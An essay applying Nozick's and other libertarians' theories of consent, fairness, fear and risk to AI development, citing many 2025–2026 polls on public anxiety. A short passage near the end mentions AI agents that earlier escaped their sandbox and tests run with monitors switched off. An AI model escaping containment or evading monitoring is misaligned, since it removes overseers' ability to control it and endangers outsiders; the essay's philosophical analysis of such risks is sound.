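A developer could use the principle of fairness to argue that people who enjoy AI should bear their share of its dangers. The argument seems strongest for a user who seeks the product out, since she has accepted a benefit in Simmons's sense. But Jones, in Simmons's example, took water that his neighbours had worked together to provide. A chatbot subscriber is more like someone who buys bottled water. She has paid for the product, and the seller has not restricted its own liberty for her sake. Simmons makes a similar point about citizens, who usually think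 of public services as something they buy with their taxes, not as a product of their neighbours' cooperation. If the chatbot is free, the developer is closer to Nozick's man who throws books into houses, although the user chose to use the chatbot.

AI medicine is a harder case. Suppose a program finds a tumour that a doctor would have missed. Health is the sort of good Klosko has in mind, and the patient might owe something for it even if she never knew her hospital used AI. It would be reasonable to ask her to let researchers study her scan, or to accept that the program sometimes makes mistakes, as doctors do.

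It doesn't follow that she must accept the risk of some other system escaping human control. Reading scans doesn't require taking that risk unless medicine needs the dangerous system as well. If hospitals could get most of the benefit from narrower programs, a developer could not cite the patient's recovery as a reason for her to bear the larger danger. If the cures depended on the dangerous system, the developer's case would be stronger, but Klosko would still require a fair distribution of gains and burdens. The distribution is hard to call fair if the owners become immensely rich and some of the people at risk cannot afford the medicine. Benefits might also compensate a person for a risk, but giving her compensation she never agreed to take does not mean she consented to the risk.

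The principle of fairness may support restraint more than it supports risk-taking. Suppose nine developers agree to a pause and a tenth carries on. The tenth gains from the others' restraint, because it faces less competition and the world is somewhat safer for its own staff. Hart's principle would let the nine demand that it stop too. Nozick would reply that they can no more force it to join than neighbours who run a public address system can force you to take a turn. On his view, a developer cannot cite the benefits she has given the public as a reason they must accept her risks, and competitors cannot cite the benefits of their pause as a reason she must join it.

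### Fried's pool of normal risks

Nozick is more sympathetic to a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried (pp. 76–77). Fried suggests that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death because they would prefer this to a ban on all such risks. Each person gains the right to endanger others slightly while pursuing her own ends, for example by driving, and grants them the same right in exchange.

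The pool rests on hypothetical consent, since nobody has signed anything, but it is more convincing than the developer's claim about the herder because the terms are nearly equal. Nozick thinks it would be fairer still for each person to pay everyone she puts at risk, but measuring all the risks and making the payments would be enormously expensive, so the pool might be a tolerable substitute. He admits that it is unfair to some people. A child who dies in traffic never gets to impose comparable risks on anyone, and the fact that every adult was once a child does little to make up for this.

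Whether AI belongs in the pool depends on who imposes its risks. If everyone in a town of 1,001 people drives, and each driver gives every other resident a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, then each resident bears a total risk of about one in a thousand and gets the use of a car in return. If instead nobody drives, but one resident owns a machine that gives each of the others a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year, the others are in about as much danger but get nothing in return.

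The owner could reply that everyone is equally free to build such a machine. That is formally true, and Nozick often cares more about people's liberties than about what they can afford. But Fried's argument depends on a trade people would willingly make, and hardly anyone would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death in exchange for the right to spend billions of dollars on a data centre.

A better reply is that companies often impose risks on behalf of many customers. A few airlines fly over the houses of people who have never boarded a plane, and most of us think this is acceptable. As more people send AI agents to run their errands, and meet the agents others have sent, they will become like drivers on a shared road. Ordinary damage from AI could then belong to the pool, perhaps with compensation for people who are hurt. A self-driving car that kills no more often than a human driver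 seems to belong there already.

The risk of extinction does not belong in Fried's risk pool, even if most people come to use AI. The people in Fried's account accept danger to pursue their own ends, and they expect nearly everyone to survive to do so. His proposal also covers only normal risks, and a risk to everyone's life at once does not become normal just because several companies are taking it.

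### Buy-in and majority votes

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that people could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and when the project had "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complained that companies were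 pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

The public seems to have doubts too. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post about the letter, quoted a survey in which 64% of people opposed developing superhuman AI without proof that it was safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. If those figures are even roughly right, the expense of asking people doesn't justify going ahead without their consent.

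But public buy-in is not consent in Nozick's sense, because a public can support something that many of its members reject. Nozick considers whether people might have rights that depend on what others think, such as a right to do something if 51 or 85 percent agree, and concludes that no individual's rights take this form (p. 89). When a majority votes for a risk, only its own members have consented to it. With most risks, those members could then take the risk with one another, but they cannot confine the dangers of superintelligence to themselves.

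Other social contract theorists gave majorities more power, but based that power on an earlier unanimous agreement. Simmons reads Hobbes and Locke as saying that everyone who founds a political community agrees to accept whatever government the majority chooses. Later generations need to consent for themselves, so these theorists treated residence as a sign of tacit consent. No such founding agreement covers the whole world, so even if an American election could bind Americans to a risk, it could hardly bind Kenyans.

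Supporters of public buy-in might say instead that people have a right to a say in decisions that greatly affect their lives. Nozick rejects this (pp. 268–270). If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them, but they do not get to vote on it. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini thought of retiring, his musicians had no right to a vote either, though their livelihoods were at stake. By the same reasoning, a translator who loses her clients to an AI system has no right to vote on whether its developer may sell it. Nozick's argument does not cover acts that would violate a person's rights. Someone whom a developer wrongly endangers therefore has more than a say, because she can refuse the risk regardless of what the majority decides.

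Nozick uses a satirical tale, "Demoktesis", to explain his distrust of collective decisions about individuals' lives (pp. 280–290). People sell shares in the right to decide what they wear, what drugs they take and whom they marry. After much trading, everyone owns one share in everyone else, and they settle each person's affairs at one mass meeting. No one has a single master any longer, but others' powers over each person are as extensive as before.

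A defender of democracy can fairly object that somebody has to decide about superintelligence. If developers go ahead, they endanger people who said no, and if a government stops them, it disappoints people who said yes. A vote treats the two sides equally, whereas a rule of unanimous consent lets one person overrule everyone else. Nozick would answer that the two sides do not have equal claims. A patient who hopes for a cure has no right to have a developer invent it, but a person whose life is in danger has a right not to be killed. This answer is persuasive if the danger is serious, but much less so if the danger is remote, because the developer is also entitled to be left alone.

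For Nozick, the scientific consensus therefore matters more than public buy-in. If scientists showed that superintelligence posed too little danger to violate anyone's rights, a majority that merely disliked it would have no right to forbid it. If the danger remained serious and ninety percent of the world's people voted to accept it, about 800 million people would still not have agreed.

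## Fear as a reason to prohibit, and public anxiety about AI

People who never agreed to a risk may also be afraid of it. Nozick thinks that fear can justify prohibiting an act even if the person who does it would fully compensate everyone he hurt (pp. 65–71). A developer with enough money could meet many complaints by promising to pay for any damage, but if Nozick is right, that promise does not meet the complaint about fear.

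### The offer of a broken arm

Suppose X hears that Y slipped in front of somebody's house, broke his arm and won $2,000 in compensation. X may think Y was lucky, since the money makes up for the injury. Then a stranger tells X that he may break X's arm during the next month, and that he will pay X $2,000 if he does and nothing if he doesn't. Nozick expects that X will not feel lucky and will spend the month on edge, starting at noises behind him.

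The argument that Nozick builds on this example has four steps:

1. People fear some acts even when they are certain of full compensation.
2. If the law permits those acts as long as the victims receive compensation, many people who never become victims will be afraid.
3. Nobody compensates those people for their fear.
4. The public therefore has a legitimate interest in stopping such acts, and may prohibit and punish them.

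Compensation removes some fears. Nozick says that if someone warned him that his car might disappear for a while next month, and promised to pay for the loss and the inconvenience, he would not be nervous. He finds it puzzling that a broken arm is different. X, who fears that a stranger will break his arm, would be no worse off on balance if compensated, yet he would still be afraid if the stranger offered $500 more than enough to compensate him. He would also fear a machine that could only break his arm, so he is not merely worried that the stranger will go too far. Nozick concludes that people fear parts of a package, whatever they think of the whole. They may fear humiliation or disgrace as well as pain.

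An attacker could compensate his victim for the injury and perhaps for the weeks of dread before it. But he did not cause the dread of everyone else, who are afraid because the law allows such attacks. Nozick considers two ways to prevent or compensate this wider fear. Attackers might pay their victims at once and bribe them to keep quiet. People would still know that the law permitted attacks, though, and without reports they could not estimate their own risk. Or an attacker might announce his plans and pay everyone the announcement frightened. Almost no one could afford this, and people would worry about announcements they had missed. Nozick admits, however, that this last worry may be too faint to justify a ban.

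Nozick asks whether the argument is too utilitarian, since it punishes an attacker partly for fear that he did not cause. He answers that we must consider the effects of permitting an act as well as the effects of the act itself. This is a large concession for someone who rejects a utilitarianism of rights, and he leaves its implications for others to investigate. His answer is easier to accept for assault, because the attacker had no right to break anyone's arm. A developer whose systems have never hurt anybody has a stronger complaint, because a state that closes her laboratory only to calm other people comes close to sacrificing her for their peace of mind.

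### Private and public wrongs

Nozick uses fear to distinguish private wrongs from wrongs with a public component. A private wrong, such as taking a car, is one that people do not fear if they know they will be fully compensated, so only the injured person needs to be paid. A public wrong, such as breaking an arm, is one that people fear even with that assurance.

Much of the ordinary damage from AI is private in this sense. If a delivery robot dents a parked car, or an automated assistant orders the wrong goods, few people will worry about it as long as somebody pays for the damage. Misuse is more often public. A bank might refund a father who sent money to a criminal who used AI to imitate his daughter's voice, but other parents may still fear being fooled in the same way. Using AI to make a poison is clearly a public wrong. So is releasing a system that is likely to kill people, although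 nobody could fully compensate those it killed.

It is not always clear whether a harm causes fear that compensation cannot remove. A company may care only about its costs when an AI agent breaks into its servers, but if the agent breaks into a hospital's records, patients may fear that it will reveal things they are ashamed of, and money will not remove that fear. Even a serious harm may frighten nobody if it is unlikely enough, as Nozick notes (p. 72). Most people cross the road in front of self-driving cars without dread, though a car could kill them. Fear may also come only from many small risks combined, with no single developer responsible for it.

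### Limits of the argument

Since only a boundary crossing may be prohibited (p. 67), fear alone never justifies a ban. If it did, carriage makers terrified of bankruptcy could have banned cars.

Nozick also assumes that making attackers pay their victims would not prevent enough attacks to stop people from being afraid (p. 69). If it would, the argument from fear fails, and only his other objections to forced exchanges remain. For some AI harms, payment might be enough. If victims could reliably trace intrusions to developers, and developers had to pay for every one, intrusions might become too rare to worry about. Payment is less likely to deter a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a weapon, since he does not expect to pay anybody, though the prospect of paying might make the chatbot's developer more careful.

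Nozick's third doubt is that people who grew up among frequent, unpredictable attacks might learn to tolerate them (p. 70). If so, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we prohibit attacks, because people in a different society might not feel it.

There is a little evidence on whether people get used to AI. In the annual Chapman Survey of American Fears, which interviewed 1,221 adults in April 2026, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared it would harm the political process, against 55% of those who never used it, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Using AI may reduce fear, or fearful people may avoid AI. However, growing up with the technology does not seem to make people fond of it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 65% of adults under 30 called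 AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, in an October poll of 2,545 American adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

If people lost their fear of AI while the danger stayed the same, Nozick's argument would give less reason to restrict AI, although people would be no safer. This suggests that fear should not be the main reason for prohibiting a deadly risk, though it can add to a case based on the danger itself.

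### How many people fear for their lives

Many Americans say they worry that AI could kill everyone, but the share depends heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on September 30, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Newspaper headlines about such polls usually give the sum, here 73%.

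Earlier that month, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico about the same danger. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary, which combines the three groups into the 63% who think AI "could destroy humanity one day". In the ABC poll, only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

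The 73% figure probably overstates the fear relevant to Nozick's argument, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something she rarely thinks about. The 33% figure is more useful, but even someone who thinks a risk is high may not be afraid. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, whereas Nozick's X, who fears having his arm broken, would surely have listed that threat.

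This does not prove that the voters were calm. Someone may be afraid of dying of cancer without voting on it, and a person who sees no way to prevent extinction may prefer to vote on rents. Nozick himself asked how anyone could measure fear that appears only as general tension. But if most voters who expect extinction carry on much as before, the second step of his argument, that permitting the act makes people afraid, is much less certain for AI than for assault.

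The Chapman survey asks people directly whether they are afraid. Gazzetta reports that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and that 49.7% feared it would hurt the economy. These fears ranked third and seventh in the survey, and corrupt officials ranked first with 61.1%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) presented this as AI climbing the list, but the researchers had not asked specifically about AI in earlier years, so the ranking does not show that the fear has grown. The two fears also don't fit Nozick's argument well. Harm to the political process, for example, could mean vote tampering, which would violate somebody's rights, or a flood of bad arguments, which would not.

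### Fear of other people

Americans seem more afraid of what people will do with AI than of what AI will do by itself. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in which most worried about AI models harming people on their own, and a larger share worried about people using them to harm others.

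These are fears of attack, and attacks cross boundaries. Such fears most clearly support punishing the attackers, which the law already does. To justify restricting developers as well, one must show that stopping criminals is not enough to relieve the fear and that a developer shares responsibility for what her customers do.

An older survey is weaker evidence. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports a September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults on whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of those polled, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and the question included frightening examples. It was also only about what could happen, so a person could say yes without being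 worried.

In the ABC poll, 73% of people rated the risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems as high, more than for any other risk. Hacking is a boundary crossing, but many victims might be content with compensation, as Nozick would be if his car were taken. None of these polls asked whether people would still be afraid if they were certain of compensation, so we can't use them to separate private wrongs from public ones.

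### Worries about jobs and change

Much of the public's anxiety concerns harms that would not violate anyone's rights. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, nearly twice the share that saw a high risk of extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 58% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. In the center's February and March survey of 1,330 adults, only 29% were worried about losing a job or hours themselves.

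Other polls do not show what people are afraid of. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% held that opinion. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 73% worried that companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Respondents who gave either answer might have been thinking of a massacre, unemployment or their children's homework.

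A worker may fear losing her income far more than she fears a rogue machine, but the argument from fear can't help her, just as it couldn't help the carriage makers. People who think the unemployed deserve help have better arguments than fear.

### Mistaken fear

Fear can be mistaken, and people can stir it up for their own purposes. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as ABC News noted. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups would die in the same catastrophe, so the gap suggests that politics affects what people tell pollsters. It doesn't show which group is mistaken, because liberals may have panicked or conservatives may have trusted Trump when he told them not to worry.

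Nozick's boundary condition deals with fears that have no basis. If a village believes that an astronomer's telescope is poisoning its wells, it may not ban the telescope, because the telescope poisons nobody. Exaggerated fears of a real danger are harder to judge. X knows exactly what the stranger might do to him and what he would be paid, so it seems reasonable to count only the fear that people would still feel if they were accurately informed. A government would then have to correct exaggerated fears before it prohibited anything, but it can hardly do so while experts disagree about how large the danger is.

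Developers can also create a false sense of safety. In a footnote, Nozick asks whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquilizers instead of compensation (p. 76). An advertising campaign might calm people just as well. If only people's feelings determined whether a risk was permitted, a developer could gain the right to endanger them by calming them, so the danger has to count separately.

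### A veto for the anxious

Nozick's argument that fear can justify a prohibition does not let an unusually timid person forbid whatever frightens him, because it concerns a general fear that spreads through the population. Nozick does not say how many people must be afraid, though, and he cannot easily settle it by majority, since he denies that anyone's rights depend on what 51 percent of people think. A more plausible test is whether permitting an act of a certain kind would frighten ordinary people. The answer is obvious for assault, even without a poll, but not for training a powerful AI system, which a third of Americans think carries a high risk of extinction.

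Nozick also requires those who forbid risky acts to compensate the people they disadvantage, so a ban on AI would burden the people who wanted it. Most frightened people want less than a ban. CBS News found that very few Americans would stop AI completely and that most preferred to slow it down. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% would stop the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. If safety standards calmed the public, Nozick's argument from fear would give no reason for stricter measures.

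### Developers who announce the danger

Some of the most alarming warnings come from people who build AI. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic resigned because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. If these warnings frighten the public, a prohibition based on fear seems to punish companies for honesty, while a company that said nothing could carry on.

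Nozick's example of the bribed victims suggests a reply. People who know that the law permits secret attacks are afraid partly because they cannot find out how likely an attack is. If developers kept quiet about the dangers of their work, people who suspected this would have the same reason for fear. The law should therefore restrict the dangerous act but permit or even require developers to warn of it. It should also take into account that developers may exaggerate the danger, since a reputation for building dangerous machines may attract investors who want powerful ones.

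A developer who warns people and continues anyway somewhat resembles the stranger who tells X that he may break X's arm. But she does not want the harm to happen, and she may believe that her rivals would do the same work less carefully. That makes her less menacing, but it does not help the people she has frightened.

She might offer to pay them. There are about 265 million adults in the United States, so the 38% who told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned represent about 100 million people. Paying each of them $100 would cost $10 billion, which the largest developers could perhaps afford, though it would leave out everyone abroad. But some of those people would not accept any price, and no one knows whether $100 is the right price for the others. A court could hardly work it out later because, as Nozick points out, fear looks very different in hindsight (p. 68).

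## How large a risk violates a right

People can be calm about a deadly risk and terrified of a trivial one, so a government cannot use their fear to decide how much danger is too much. Nozick also considers the danger itself, asking how small a chance of killing a person would violate her rights, as killing her does (p. 74). A one-in-ten chance surely would, but a one-in-a-billion chance surely would not, since otherwise even boiling a kettle near a neighbour would violate the neighbour's rights. He looks for a principle that separates these cases but doesn't find one.

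### The threshold and the pin

The simplest principle would pick a probability, such as one in a thousand, and say that any act with a greater chance of crossing someone's boundary violates her rights. But this treats a small chance of scratching her car like an equal chance of killing her. Nozick suggests that the limit might be lower for worse harms. On one version of this idea, an act violates a person's rights if

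p × H ≥ v,

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size, and v is a fixed value that applies to all acts. Suppose v is $100. A one-in-ten chance of destroying a $1,000 bicycle would then violate the owner's rights. If we value a life at $10 million, so would a one-in-100,000 chance of killing her.

Choosing v is difficult. If it is $100, a thief who is certain to get away with $20 has caused too little expected harm to violate anyone's rights. But in Nozick's tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. So v can be no greater than the value of a pin, perhaps one cent, and a one-in-a-billion chance of death would then be a violation. Anyone who drives past the same pedestrians every morning probably exceeds that risk within a year. And since the tradition has no lower limit on how small a theft can be, v should be smaller still.

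A defender of the formula could limit it to risks and hold that theft violates rights however little is taken, but she would still have to explain why v is $100 and not $50. Legislatures often draw arbitrary lines, such as speed limits, and few people mind that 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than 70. But Nozick's rights are supposed to exist before any legislature, so he can't rely on one to set v.

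In a footnote, Nozick wonders whether it is a mistake to start from a scale of probabilities, since any point on it other than zero or one will look arbitrary (p. 75). A better theory might sort risky acts by some other feature, and might forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He thought no one had yet produced a satisfactory theory of this kind.

### Three ways to treat a risky act

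If rights do not settle which risks are too great, people still have to decide what to do about each risky act. Nozick lists three possibilities (pp. 75–76):

1. They may prohibit and punish the act, even if the person pays for any damage and even if it turns out to harm nobody.
2. They may permit it, provided he compensates the people whose boundaries he actually crosses.
3. They may permit it, provided he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not he harms them.

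Suppose a company's delivery robots give each of 1,000 households a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a $500 window. The company can expect to break ten windows, so compensating the victims would cost about $5,000, the same as paying every household $5 for the risk. Nozick points out that the households could pool their $5 payments to repair the broken windows. The two schemes can therefore have much the same result, though tracing ten owners is much easier than measuring everyone's risk.

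Paying everyone put at risk makes most sense if exposing them to the risk is itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because they know about the risk and fear it. Workers in dangerous jobs already receive something like this, since their higher wages do not depend on whether they get hurt. Paying everyone may also be the best alternative when the harm is death, because the victim can't collect afterwards.

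Nozick gives no formula for matching acts to these three treatments, but he notes that the value of an activity seems to matter. Running a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as forcing him to play Russian roulette with one bullet and a very large number of chambers. People allow the railway but forbid the roulette because the railway is worth having. In a state of nature, however, nobody has the authority to decide which activities are worth their risks.

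### Forbidding everything or nothing

The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski has argued that a strict ban on aggression leaves only two rules about risk. Either every risk counts as aggression, or no risk does until it causes harm. Both rules are hard to accept.

Under a rule that every risk violates rights, nobody could drive or fly over a house, because either might hurt someone. Critics call this the paralysis problem. In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, David Sobel (2012) imagines a pollutant from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster factories that only makes people's skin itch once a year. If people own their bodies, and the size of an infringement does not affect how wrong it is, then making a stranger itch is as hard to justify as taking his kidney. The rule would shut down much of the world's economy. Nozick saw the problem and wrote that banning every risk a person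 could not pay for "would ill fit a picture of a free society" (p. 78).

If a risk violated a right only when it caused harm, a man could hold a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers to your head, pull the trigger, hear a click and owe you nothing. An AI developer could likewise take any risk with other people's lives, and they would have no complaint unless she killed them.

Sobel thinks that Nozick's main solution is to let people cross boundaries if they compensate the owners. This works well for a dented car but badly for someone like the reclusive billionaire Howard Hughes, who is so afraid of contamination that no sum would persuade him to breathe slightly dirtier air. The philosopher Peter Railton had already made essentially the same objection, and concluded that fences around property are a poor model for morality in a world where everyone shares an environment. Sobel adds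 that people who lit fires before modern transport could not have reached everyone their smoke affected, let alone paid them.

Other libertarians have tried making exceptions. Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka suggest that people's rights over themselves might not cover crossings that are very improbable, trivial or unforeseeable, or that bring enormous benefits to others. The exception for improbable crossings is the one that matters most here, and Sobel raises several objections to it:

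- It would allow Russian roulette on strangers if the gun had enough chambers. It would also allow a state to hold a lottery that took organs from a few unlucky citizens.
- A tiny increase in risk, from just below the limit to just above it, would turn a harmless act into a serious wrong.
- It looks only at the risk to each person. Releasing a chemical that gives one man a one-in-a-billion chance of dying is very different from releasing it on a billion people, one of whom will probably die.
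- It ignores what the act is for. Suppose an act gives you some small chance of a benefit and gives me twice that chance of losing a benefit of the same size. It seems wrong even if both chances are tiny.

The objection about numbers is the most important one for AI. A limit on individual risk that seems reasonable for a driver who endangers a few hundred people would also let a developer impose that risk on everyone alive.

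### Rothbard's overt act

Rothbard, the anarchist who provoked Nozick into defending the state, does not use probabilities. *The Right to Self-Defense*, an extract from his book *The Ethics of Liberty* published by the Mises Institute, allows defensive force only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct" and shown in an overt act. The person using force must prove that the aggression has begun. By this standard, you may shoot a man who points a gun at you, but not one who gives you an angry look from across the street.

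Rothbard worries about what governments would do with a looser test. American campaigners defended the prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s partly by arguing that drinkers were more likely to commit crimes. By the same reasoning, he says, a state could force everyone to take vitamins, because people who lack them are irritable and irritable people are more likely to become criminals.

The obvious objection is that waiting for an overt act is dangerous. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (Mises Institute, 1982), Rothbard replies that people who have to wait are also safer in one respect, because nobody may attack them on mere suspicion. He claims that the law can only move risk from one person to another and cannot reduce it overall, since risk is subjective and different people's risks cannot be added up. This is hard to believe, because a law against drunk driving moves some of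 the burden onto drinkers but also reduces the number of deaths, which can be counted.

Rothbard's test forbids Russian roulette, since pointing a gun at someone and pulling the trigger is an overt act. But he quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who says that such an act must be "more than 'risky'". Barnett requires that the person specifically intend a crime and that the act tend "in some substantial degree" to accomplish it. A man who plays roulette on strangers for the thrill may not intend to kill anyone. If his gun has a million chambers, someone must also decide whether one chance in a million is substantial, which is the question Rothbard wanted to avoid.

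Pollution raises the same question. Rothbard regards it as an invasion of property, but an Econlib post points out that we all breathe carbon dioxide on one another. If Rothbard calls that too minor to be aggression, a factory owner can say the same of his smoke, and we can't tell from the principle who is right.

Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, defends a position close to Rothbard's. A robber who breaks into your house has begun an aggressive act, even if you don't know whether his gun is a toy. Known robbers who meet for pizza make a robbery more likely, but they have not begun an aggressive act, so nobody may use force to break up the meal. Warren thinks Nozick erased this distinction when he let a protective agency stop people because their methods might be dangerous, or even because the agency lacked information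 about them. Once people may use force against unknown dangers, small changes in how much risk they tolerate make enormous differences to what a state may do.

His warning is fair. If ignorance of the danger is enough to justify force, a government could close any laboratory it did not understand. But Warren admits in a note that a rule against aggressive acts would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Training a powerful AI system is much more like a dangerous experiment than a burglary, because the developer threatens and targets nobody and may do nothing that looks like an attack before the damage occurs.

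Warren discusses an exception for imminent catastrophe, using the example of Professor Evil, who builds a machine that would destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether force is permissible in that case. Even if it is, the developer of a system with a 1% chance of causing extinction ten years from now could reply that the catastrophe is not imminent. By the time it was, it might be too late to stop it.

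### Scaling the protection to the danger

Sobel proposes that rights should be stronger against worse infringements. A person may infringe a right only if the act does much more good than harm, perhaps 20 times as much, and a smaller or less probable harm needs a smaller benefit to justify it. You may take a stranger's tennis racket without asking if you need it to save a life, but you may not take his kidney. Planes may fly overhead because the danger to each house is small and the benefits are large. The required benefit rises steadily with the risk, with no sudden jump at a threshold.

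This is the most plausible of the answers so far, but it gives up much of what Nozick wanted. He held that no one may sacrifice one person for a greater benefit to others, while Sobel allows it if the benefit is great enough. According to a column from the Mises Institute, the political theorist Nicola Mulkeen objects that such proposals make rights less important than social utility, which is what defenders of rights set out to deny. Under Nozick's side constraints, a developer could not justify a dangerous system by arguing that it will save more people than it kills, but Sobel's scale permits that argument if the system will save many more.

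David McCarthy and John Oberdiek hold that people have rights against being exposed to risk, even if no harm follows. Oberdiek's reason is that risk takes away safe options and so reduces a person's autonomy. Suppose someone buries a mine under one of ten paths across a field. A walker who happens to choose another path is unhurt, but the mine left her one fewer safe way across. This account explains well what is wrong with Russian roulette when the gun does not fire. It also suits the risk of losing control of AI, which leaves people no safe path. But it still needs a threshold for how dangerous a path must be before it stops being safe, since a stray golf ball might land on any of them.

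### Acting without knowing

Anyone in a state of nature may punish a criminal, so Nozick has to explain what is wrong with an independent punishing a guilty man by an unreliable method. The principle about knowledge that he uses for this (pp. 105–107) does not depend on a numerical threshold of risk.

Nozick holds that a person can have a right to do something and still act wrongly if he does not know he has it. Suppose anyone may take stolen goods from a thief, and a man takes a bicycle from a stranger without knowing that the stranger stole it. He has not violated the thief's rights, but he should not have taken the bicycle, because he had no reason to think he was allowed to.

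Nozick states the principle in three versions, each weaker than the last. Under the strongest, if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, nobody may do it without knowing that the condition holds. The second applies only to people who know this about the act. The weakest, which Nozick relies on, requires these people only to have checked that the condition holds from the best feasible position, which avoids arguments about whether anyone ever knows anything. Nozick does not require certainty, and he accepts that any workable system of punishment will sometimes convict the innocent (p. 96).

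The principle suits punishment, which is wrong by default, but it would again prohibit too much ordinary activity if it covered acts like driving. Whether it suits the release of an AI system therefore depends largely on whether release is more like driving or punishment.

A program that reads medical scans is like driving, because it is normally harmless but occasionally goes wrong. OpenAI's July tests were closer to punishment. After the earlier escapes, the company had good reason to believe its agents might attack outsiders unless the sandbox held. By leaving its monitors off, it gave up the best feasible position for finding out whether the sandbox was holding.

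Superintelligence is the disputed case. Some researchers believe that a system far more capable than people would kill them unless its makers had first solved several hard problems. If a developer agrees, the principle forbids her to build such a system until she has ascertained that the problems are solved. A developer who thinks such systems are safe by default can say that the principle does not apply to her. Even if she is sincere, that does not show she is right, because someone who relies on tea leaves can also be sincere.

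It is also unclear what counts as feasible. If today's tests cannot show that a system is safe, the developer may not proceed merely because she has done everything feasible, just as a judge may not convict merely because he has looked everywhere for evidence and found none. If better tests might exist in five years, the developer could put herself in a better position to judge the system's safety by waiting, although some people would go without the system's benefits in the meantime.

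The principle also binds anyone who wants to stop the developer. Nozick says that people may punish a violator only if they have themselves ascertained the violation from the best position, so a government may not act on a rumour. But it would need to prove only that she went ahead without properly checking, not that the system is dangerous. A court could establish her failure to check from her test records, just as it could convict the tea-leaf reader without retrying his victim.

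Nozick adds that people must tolerate methods roughly as reliable as their own, and may forbid only much riskier ones (p. 98). This rule protects a developer whose tests are a little worse than her rival's. It does not help when each side thinks the other's methods are very dangerous, and Nozick doubts that any procedure could settle such a dispute.

### Estimates of the danger

People disagree at least that deeply about AI. In summer 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median estimate was 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates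 hardly moved closer together.

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median respondent said 5%. When the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. A specific cause can't be more probable than all causes together, so these numbers are at best rough guesses. (Different respondents answered the two questions, which is why nobody noticed the contradiction.)

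Both exercises predate the systems and escapes of 2026, so they don't show what the same people would say today. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is recent, but it is one man's opinion. No one can check these figures against a record of past extinctions, as an insurer checks its estimates against past fires. The figures also concern AI as a whole, not any one company's work.

### What the answers imply

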